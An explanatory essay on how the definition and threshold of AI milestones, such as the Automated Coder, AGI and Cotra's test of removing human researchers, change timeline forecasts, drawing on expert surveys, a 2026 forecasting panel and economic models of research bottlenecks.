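# Defining powerful-AI milestones, and how the choice of threshold moves timeline forecasts

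## Milestones, timelines and why definitions matter

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning a stated level of ability or influence. Milestones range from an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company to machines that could keep maintaining and multiplying themselves if every human died. Forecast dates for them run from next year to the next century. Officials, investors and the heads of AI companies plan around these dates.

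A careful timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might arrive, and it may include some chance that the milestone never arrives. One such milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defined the AC and published forecasts for it in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Brendan Halstead put a 60% probability on the AC arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

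People usually quote such a distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Halstead's median must fall before January 2030, since the forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival by then. But the median doesn't show the 20% chance of the milestone not arriving by January 2035. It can also leave out a substantial chance of early arrival, which matters more to anyone preparing for the worst. In June 2025, Halstead's colleague Eli Lifland had a median of roughly 2032 for AGI (artificial general intelligence) but still gave it a 15 to 20% chance of arriving by 2027, according to a collection of forecasts by FutureSearch.

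Median forecasts change as evidence comes in, even when the milestone stays the same. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, the third author of the August forecasts, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. But two medians can also differ because the forecasters have different events in mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that this accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about timelines. It does not account for all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very different views. Definitions also affect policy advice. In policy exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants'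 recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

AGI used to be the default event to forecast, but it no longer separates forecasters well because some people think it is already here. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the evidence for AGI was clear (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Neither named a definition, test or threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*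 (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists.

One problem with the term AGI is that it mixes breadth with level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On some older definitions, AGI therefore arrived years ago. Knowing whether someone thinks AGI has arrived also tells us very little about what they expect to happen next. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who tries to avoid the word, wrote about this in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra thinks AI does not yet qualify as AGI, but expects that within ten years it will more likely than not be able to survive without people. Cotra bets that many who say AGI has arrived would find that forecast absolutely crazy.

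### Why forecasters single out AI research

Several of the more precise milestones concern AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this work in terms of two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments for training.

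The boundaries of AI R&D are less settled. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips insofar as it improves AI. Cotra puts chips, factories and power plants in a separate category, AI production, and forecasts later dates for it.

AI R&D gets special attention because if AI does the work of improving AI, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Research ordinarily has diminishing returns, since the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that, once AI automates AI research, this feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome those diminishing returns. The workshop participants focused on two risks. A fast loop would leave people less time to notice new dangers, and a research process with fewer people in it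 would be harder to understand and correct.

They disagreed about whether the loop would keep accelerating. Some pictured a productivity gain that starts at perhaps 20% and climbs to 10x, 100x and 1000x as AI takes over more of the work. Others expected capabilities to level off even as research became more automated, because the results would be too small to sustain further gains. A third view rests on Amdahl's law, a computer science rule about bottlenecks. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly, the remaining quarter would take as long as before, so the whole could go at most four times as fast. Another possibility is that people keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

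Toner and colleagues doubted that data would settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away the other's evidence. Since then, in November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to move their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A doubling makes it hard to keep treating AI as just another office tool, but it would also fit a speedup that levels off at three or four times the historical rate.

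### What a definition has to settle

Anyone forecasting the automation of AI R&D, or of anything else, has to settle at least five things before a date means much.

One difference between milestones is the domain they cover. The Automated Coder covers only programming. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), another milestone of the AI Futures Project, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a milestone of the same name that also covers the physical world, including robots and mines. The time between these milestones depends on how readily skill at AI research carries over to other work, and the workshop participants disagreed about this too. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI R&D would succeed at much else. Others expected each new field to need costly data collection or slow trial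 and error in the real world. Widening the domain might therefore add months to one person's forecast and many years to another's.

A definition also needs a comparison, and forecasters use several:

- Take the people away and see how far output falls. This is the human-removal slowdown. Cotra has defined full automation of AI R&D this way, with a limit of 25% that Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary".
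- Take the machines away and see how far output falls, which gives the machine-removal slowdown.
- Measure uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the speed of some kind of work.
- Set the AI against a human expert on the same tasks, as TED-AI does.

These measures can give very different results for the same laboratory. AI might make its researchers five times as fast, an enormous uplift, while work would still stop if the researchers left. The slowdown from losing the AI and the slowdown from losing the people don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more useful and losing either can be ruinous. The Automated Coder milestone depends on which of the two the company would rather give up.

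Another part of a definition is its threshold, the level a measured quantity must reach before the milestone counts as met. Some definitions give a number, but many describe the threshold only in words, which makes large differences between them hard to see. One survey definition of high-level machine intelligence requires AI to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than matching top experts at virtually all tasks. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work" without specifying which work qualifies or how much of it counts as "most".

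Forecasting websites have to be more precise, because somebody must eventually decide whether the event has happened. They write criteria that a judge can check, and these tend to describe something narrower and easier to achieve. On Metaculus, one such site, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria less demanding than many common definitions. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes market forecasts earlier than those from expert surveys.

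A milestone can concern what AI could do or what people actually use it to do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its use in products and workflows, and both from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Productivity gains from electricity across American manufacturing lagged adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity's lag is a poor guide to AI's. Some milestones require both capability and deployment. For example, a population of AIs is not self-sufficient if humans still run all the power stations, even if an AI could run one.

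Finally, forecasts rest on conditions that readers often miss. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some authors explicitly assumed that they did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group then decided all its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

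The newest forecast carries a similar condition. In November, all its authors predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They use the term to mean, roughly, AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A reader who expects a deliberate slowdown could accept the whole forecast and still give a later date.

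### How far a higher threshold moves the date

For quantities that grow steadily, simple arithmetic gives the effect of a stricter definition. Suppose a quantity doubles every *d* months, stands at *Q* today and must reach *T*. It has log₂(*T*/*Q*) doublings to go, so the wait is *d* × log₂(*T*/*Q*) months. Now raise the threshold by a factor *r*. The wait grows by

delay = *d* × log₂(*r*)

and today's level has dropped out. With a doubling time of six months and a threshold four times as high, the delay is two doublings, or 12 months. Someone who expected the milestone in one year must now say two. Someone who expected it in thirty years must say thirty-one, a change of about 3%.

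The formula can be applied to a real milestone, the Automated Coder, using Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2x, with the part above 1x doubling every five months, and placed the milestone at 20x. The part above 1x then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The group's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x in the median case, and using that figure adds three and a half months. Measuring present uplift can be a bigger problem than choosing the threshold. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound on present uplift, and starting from there instead of 2x would add about 23 months.

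The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up its own improvement, as in the loop described above, the doublings get shorter and a higher threshold adds less time than the formula predicts. If progress levels off, AI may never reach the higher threshold.

Some milestones are also hard to express as a number. The AI Futures Project used to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. In August the group acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

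Cotra also claims in Planned Obsolescence that for people whose timelines are in the range of a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median. The one-year example above fits this claim, but the thirty-year example is a little misleading because it assumes six-month doublings. Thirty years would then contain sixty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion billion. Hardly anyone with a thirty-year forecast has that in mind, and they more likely expect slower doublings. Dividing the delay by the original wait cancels *d* and leaves log₂(*r*) / log₂(*T*/*Q*), so for a given *r* the proportional change depends on how many doublings remain, however many years they take. With two doublings to go at fifteen years each, a fourfold higher threshold would turn thirty years into sixty.

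A well-known case suggests that long forecasts can be just as sensitive to wording as short ones. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for two descriptions of machines that outperform people at work were 69 years apart.

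## Expert surveys: all tasks or all occupations

The 69-year gap comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results together with those of a nearly identical survey from 2022, which had 738 respondents. The series began in 2016 with 352 respondents, whose answers appear in Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

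Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in her *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods that the results would come soon, but the AI Impacts blog lists no later post. The dates below therefore record what AI researchers expected three or more years ago, and they are now mainly useful for showing how much the wording of a question can matter.

Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers deliberately chose a stricter definition than Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's older one, which refers to "most human professions".

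Other respondents forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once machines, without human help, can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers explained that this means people could build machines to "carry out the task" in any occupation, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than a person would. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

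In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different people answered the two questions, giving 1,714 answers on tasks and 774 on occupations. They were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average, and the gap has to come from the questions.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. These are the years in which the averaged probability reaches 50%:

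| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap seems more stable as a ratio than in calendar years. Counted from 2023, the dates for a 50% chance were 24 years away for every task and 93 for every occupation, nearly four times as long. The ratio was similar for a 10% chance, with dates of 2027 and 2037, or 4 and 14 years away. In 2016 the ratio at 50% was lower, about 2.7. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, both waits shrank by roughly a third. The two groups seem to have reacted to the news in the same way, although they were answering on different scales.

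In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to be able to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the forecast by about six times as much.

### Why the gap is puzzling

Automating every occupation should take no longer than automating every task. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, and the survey's definition refers to it as "the task". Once machines do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. If anything, occupations should be automated first, because many tasks are not part of any occupation. Grace and colleagues accept most of this reasoning and write that they do not know why the two forecasts differ.

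Saying that a job is more than its tasks reconciles the answers about tasks and occupations only if respondents had a narrower idea of a task than "every task" allows. Deciding what to do next, noticing that a plan has failed and keeping track of the whole job are also tasks.

Many respondents to the 2023 survey probably read "every task" as something closer to "tasks in general". Other random subsets of respondents forecast when AI would be able to do single tasks. They put solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, three years later than the forecast for every task. They put routinely proving theorems fit for a top journal 22 years away. Each of these forecasts rests on only about 250 answers, so a difference of three years may be noise. Still, the date for every task should be no earlier than the date for any single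 task, and it instead falls among the dates for the harder ones.

Respondents who forecast full automation had more help in taking "all" literally. They first gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. Respondents who forecast tasks had no such preliminary questions. If this difference explains the later date for full automation, that date reflects a more careful reading of the question, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast of AI. AI Impacts could test this explanation by omitting the preliminary questions for a random half of the full-automation group.

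### Other explanations

The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists several further possibilities. Most of them look too small.

The jobs that respondents named as likely to be automated last do not fit well with the idea that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". Computer and mathematical work was named most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners, and managers. No manual trade made the top five. Respondents also thought a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, well before the date they gave for machines doing every task.

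Respondents may have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction not to, since "full automation of labor" suggests people losing their jobs more than "high-level machine intelligence" does. But anyone who considered adoption when answering about all occupations would presumably have done the same for single occupations, and some of those dates were early. In 2016, respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. Even an adoption lag as long as electricity's, which was two to four decades, would explain at most slightly more than half of the 69-year gap.

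Another difference is that only the people forecasting tasks had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those forecasting occupations could allow for wars and collapses. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the original method, and the probability of full automation reached only 20% in 2051. By then the probability for every task had passed 50%. For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have needed to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that halts progress by mid-century, which is hard to believe.

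Careless answers are another possible explanation for the gap. The researchers threw out 555 of 17,793 answers about dates, or about 3%, because the probability that a milestone had happened fell over time, which is impossible. However, random carelessness should affect both groups alike, and it would not push the gap in the same direction in three separate surveys. Grace adds that respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and that the team had tested the wording on people who thought aloud as they answered. This doesn't show that respondents thought for long, though. The whole survey took about 16 minutes, and wording can sway quick answers.

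That leaves the warm-up questions and the habit of picturing each job as a whole as the best candidate explanations, mainly by elimination. Answers to a third type of question also suggest that the occupation date is the outlier. The researchers asked how far each respondent's own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since that person started working in it. Extrapolating at the same pace gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations.

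Another weakness of the 2116 date is that it reflects hardly anyone's opinion. Adamczewski looked at the individual curves and found that the probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. The 50% probability in 2116 comes from averaging these two groups. The answers about tasks show no such split. Perhaps many people can think of one job they believe machines will never do, which is enough to rule out "all occupations".

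### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second wording effect runs through the whole survey. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years: in how many years will there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance? The other half saw fixed years and supplied the probabilities: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For the question about every task, the last figure was 40 years. This was a slip in an early round that the researchers kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.)

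In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, since both produce points on the same probability curve. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

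Adamczewski's tables of raw answers, before any curve-fitting, show both wording effects at once. Each cell gives the median response:

| | Respondent supplies the year | Respondent supplies the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 10% chance within 50 years |

So the same population of experts, asked in the same month about what is arguably one event, can appear either to expect it in 20 years or to think it unlikely within 50. The table also shows that the gap between tasks and occupations is not a statistical artifact.

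Nobody has a settled explanation for this second effect. One guess is that people who see 10, 20 and 40 years in the question may assume these are sensible dates and spread their probability across them. It is also unclear which form gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged them in 2016.

Adamczewski would also pool the answers on tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, because people otherwise pick the date they like. This produces a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, partly because Adamczewski also takes the median across respondents instead of the mean. In a small check of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the date for all tasks, and one gave both. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" uses only the date for all tasks, which is the earlier of the two.

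Pooling makes sense if the two questions are noisy measures of a single belief. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled estimate of 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski's other advice, to quote a range such as 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year, is easier to accept.

### AI researchers on their own job

Automating one of the four warm-up occupations, AI researcher, comes close to automating AI R&D. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Europe thought it would take 80 years to automate this job fully. Those from Asia said 109 years and those from North America 124. Yet the same survey forecast that machines would be able to do every task in 45 years, decades before respondents expected their own job to be fully automated.

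The Asian group even expected the job of AI researcher to be automated five years later than *all* occupations, which they expected to take 104 years. The groups were small, and fitted curves can produce oddities like this. But the result suggests that respondents saw their own occupation as about as hard to automate as any.

Respondents expected AI to automate parts of an AI researcher's job much sooner than the whole job. In 2023, they expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine-learning study within 12 years. Within 19 years, they expected it to be able to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper that a leading conference might accept. That covers a good part of what an AI researcher does, so estimates of when AI research will be automated could differ greatly depending on whether the threshold is writing a paper or replacing the researcher.

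Between 2016 and 2023, forecasts for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later, while the forecast for AI researchers moved earlier. Today's specialist forecasts are much shorter. The AI Futures Project's dates for the Automated Coder, which covers only the programming part of AI research, are mostly just years away.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent set of expert dates. The institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and members of the public. The survey's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

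The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition combines tasks and occupations, the two units that caused trouble for AI Impacts. It covers every occupation and states how much of each one the AI must be able to do, so respondents don't have to decide whether a job is more than its tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) had also used a 90% threshold, but applied it to all economically relevant tasks together and compared AI with the median paid worker. Under that wording, AI could fail completely at a few occupations and still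 qualify.

It is hard to say whether the 2026 bar is higher or lower than AI Impacts' "every task". It is looser in that it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and allows the AI to cost more than a person. It is stricter in that it uses a strong professional as the standard and requires a product on sale, while AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. The institute's footnote also differs slightly from the full definition. It describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the full definition uses the 90th percentile, which is below the top.

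The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The assumption makes these dates earlier than an ordinary median, because it sets aside every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never. Suppose *p* is the chance of arrival this century and *G*(*t*) is the chance of arrival by year *t*, given that it comes this century. The overall chance by year *t* is then

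*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*)

With *p* at 80%, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when *G* reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, in about 2057. This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it puts the experts' ordinary median about seven years later than the headline. The effect grows quickly as *p* falls. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance this century might also say 2050, but their ordinary median lies beyond 2100 or does not exist.

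The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists under this definition, not when AGI would exist. Agreement could lag years behind the event, given how much people already argue about the term. This difference has caused confusion before, and the institute reworded a result in *Introducing LEAP*, its report on an earlier wave, because the report had presented forecasts of what the panel would think as plain probabilities.

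Panelists in the same wave also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 using the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts on average gave a 70% chance of level 8 or higher, but their dates for AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They evidently expect AI to matter as much as electricity well before it outperforms strong professionals in every office job, so a milestone based on influence can produce much earlier dates than one based on ability.

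These forecasts may already be out of date. The longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the rise the panel had expected over a little more than eight months came in under three weeks. That is a reason to expect earlier dates the next time the institute asks, though a single surprise on one benchmark doesn't refute a median of 2050.

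## Cotra's test: removing the human researchers

The survey definitions compare machines with people one task or one job at a time. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, instead defined full automation of AI R&D at the level of a whole company. AI R&D counts as fully automated if dismissing all the members of technical staff (researchers and engineers) at the leading AI company would slow its "rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks" by less than 25%. Progress that used to take three months would then take less than four.

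When Cotra published the definition in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she thought technical progress "would basically grind to a halt" without the human staff. The slowdown from removing them was therefore close to 100% and would have to shrink a great deal to reach the milestone. Cotra imagined that at the milestone, human researchers would give teams of thousands of AI agents broad goals that would each take one person several years. The agents would run dozens of experiments across hundreds of chips on their own.

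The test doesn't require listing what AI researchers do or deciding whether their job is more than its tasks. If people contribute something hard to name, such as noticing that a line of work is no longer productive, removing them would still slow research. However, nobody is likely to observe the event the test describes.

Three months later, in *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) explained that the arbitrary 25% limit was meant to describe AI "somewhat better than parity". Cotra also defined parity, along with a weaker and a stronger milestone.

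### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Adequacy is the first point at which the human-removal slowdown drops below 100%, meaning that machines left to themselves get something done, however slowly. No major sector of the economy has reached it (tractors, for example, don't farm on their own). Cotra expects people to miss the moment when AI research reaches it, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. In April, Cotra guessed that agents left alone at an AI company would get badly stuck within weeks, but wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing a lot of terrible code might still advance AI a little over several years.

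At parity, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would. People may still be much better at important parts of the work, and removing them may still slow research a lot. AI reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise productivity, as it already would in chess.

It isn't obvious what losing the AI would mean at a company whose product is AI. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a clearer version of the test, in which a field reaches parity when you would be better off firing everyone who works in it than going back to the AI of 2020.

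The slowdown from removing the human researchers and the slowdown from removing the AI can add up to far more than 100%, because the researchers and the AI depend on each other. The two slowdowns would add up to 100% if the researchers and the AI worked independently.

They can also add up to much less. Suppose a laboratory is so short of computing power that its people alone could keep up 90% of the current pace, and its AI alone 80%. Losing the AI would slow research by 10% and losing the people would slow it by 20%, so the laboratory meets Cotra's 25% limit but hasn't reached parity. The 25% milestone therefore comes after parity only if AI has become very valuable by then, which Cotra seems to assume.

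### A project with ten stages

A hypothetical project shows how far apart these milestones can be. It has ten sequential stages that each take a person one week, so people alone take 10 weeks. AI does nine of the stages in 0.1 weeks each and needs *m* weeks for the tenth, which might be deciding whether a surprising result is real.

Working together, they take 1.9 weeks: 0.9 for the AI's nine stages and 1 for the person's. AI alone takes 0.9 + *m*. The human-removal slowdown is therefore

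slowdown = 1 − 1.9 / (0.9 + *m*)

The last column of the table assumes that *m* halves every six months.

| Weeks AI needs for the tenth stage (*m*) | Weeks for AI alone to do the project | Human-removal slowdown | Months until no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | 190 | 99% | 45 |
| 9.1 | 10 | 81% (parity) | 19 |
| 2.9 | 3.8 | 50% | 9 |
| 1.63 | 2.53 | 25% | 4 |
| 1.21 | 2.11 | 10% | 2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0% | 0 |

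Parity comes when AI alone is as fast as people alone, at *m* = 9.1. Removing either one then causes an 81% slowdown, so the two slowdowns add up to 162%. It takes about 15 months to get from parity to Cotra's threshold of a 25% slowdown, and about 4 more to reach no slowdown. A 10% threshold would be reached less than three months later than the 25% one, and a 50% threshold about five months earlier.

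If AI can't do the tenth stage at all, the slowdown is 100%, even though AI does the other nine and makes the team more than five times as fast as people working without it.

Better AI can also increase the slowdown. Suppose *m* stays at 1.63 but AI becomes fast enough that the other nine stages take almost no time. The team now needs 1 week and AI alone needs 1.63, so the slowdown rises from 25% to 39%. People become more valuable because the only stage that still takes much time is the one they do better than AI. A company could in principle pass Cotra's test one year and fail it the next because its AI had improved.

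The slowdown never becomes negative in this example, so there is no supremacy. Once *m* falls below 1, the company gives the tenth stage to the AI and people have nothing left to do, so removing them changes nothing. Removing them helps only if involving them takes extra money or time, such as their pay or the time needed to explain the work to them. Suppose a person needs 0.3 weeks to read up on the project before starting the tenth stage. The team then takes 2.2 weeks, and AI alone is faster as soon as *m* drops below 1.3, when it is still slower than a person at the stage itself. A company would notice this only if it kept involving people after their help had stopped being worth the extra time or money, perhaps out of habit or caution.

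### Economic models of research bottlenecks

The ten-stage project turns out to be a special case of a published model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large collection of tasks and works out how much progress a fixed budget can buy. Three things matter: the share of tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Let *γ* be the share of tasks done by AI, *c*ᴀ the cost of having AI do a task and *c*ʜ the cost of having a person do one. Progress per dollar is then proportional to

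1 / [*γ* × *c*ᴀ^*a* + (1 − *γ*) × *c*ʜ^*a*]^(1/*a*)

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when bottlenecks are stronger. As it approaches 1, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and the costs add up. In that limit, with *γ* at 0.9, AI's cost at 0.1 and a person's at 1, the average cost is 0.19 per stage, or 1.9 for all ten, the same as above. With a lower *a*, a project can make up for an expensive task by doing more of the cheap ones. For example, a team short of good judgement about which experiment to run might run more experiments.

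Jones assumes that people can do every task and machines can do only some of them. In the main version of the model, removing the human researchers would therefore slow research by 100% until AI can do every task. To calculate parity, we have to assume that AI can also do the remaining tasks, but badly. Jones mentions this variation in a footnote.

With weaker bottlenecks (*a* at one half), parity in the ten-stage project comes at *m* = 51 instead of 9.1, about 15 months sooner. The 25% threshold comes at 2.5 instead of 1.63, only about 4 months sooner, and the wait between the two milestones grows from 15 months to 26. The choice between them therefore matters more if researchers can work around their bottlenecks.

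Jones also shows how much research speeds up when AI gets slightly better at the tasks it already does. The percentage gain in progress is the percentage gain in AI's productivity multiplied by AI's share of research spending. In the ten-stage project that share is 47%, so AI that is 10% more productive at its nine stages speeds up the project by a little over 4%. The share shrinks as AI improves. Even if AI were infinitely fast at those nine stages, the project would be less than twice as fast unless AI also got better at the tenth.

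Removing people can't help in this model either, because a research team uses people only for tasks they do more cheaply than machines. As in the example, supremacy is possible only if working with people has some drawback that the model leaves out.

Jones takes improvements in AI as given, which leaves out the feedback loop in AI R&D. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a model of that loop and whether it could sustain itself. The 15 months from parity to 25% would shrink if it can, and grow if diminishing returns outweigh the feedback.

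Some models instead forecast the share of research that AI has automated. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) does this with only eight parameters. Its date of around 2032 doesn't translate directly into Cotra's terms, because if the remaining 1% were essential work that AI could not do at all, removing the human researchers would still stop the research.

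### What the test leaves open

Cotra admits that much of the January definition could be more precise. Some of the gaps could move the date more than changing the 25% would.

One is the choice of benchmarks. According to Redwood Research, AI agents do far better on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, because they can write their own tests and keep improving their work until it passes. On such tasks that need no new ideas, the time horizon at 50% reliability seemed to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, so a factor of 20 equals about 15 months of progress at that pace. Agents working alone would probably do much better on benchmarks they can run repeatedly than on ones where progress depends on judgement or expensive experiments. Most AI research depends on judgement or expensive experiments, so easy-to-check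 benchmarks would make the milestone look closer than it is.

Benchmarks may also be too noisy to reveal a 25% slowdown. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval partly to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, the interval spans about two years of progress, so the loss of three months of progress in a year would be undetectable.

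It is also unclear whether the test counts progress from larger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Progress on methods depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and in the simplest version of the model its pace grows with the square root of each. If the test covers only better methods, AI alone passes if it supplies at least 56% of the research labour that AI and people supply together (0.75 squared). If the test covers overall capability, training compute keeps growing as before, and better methods account for two thirds of progress, then the pace of progress on methods can fall by 37.5% and AI needs to supply only 39% of the labour.

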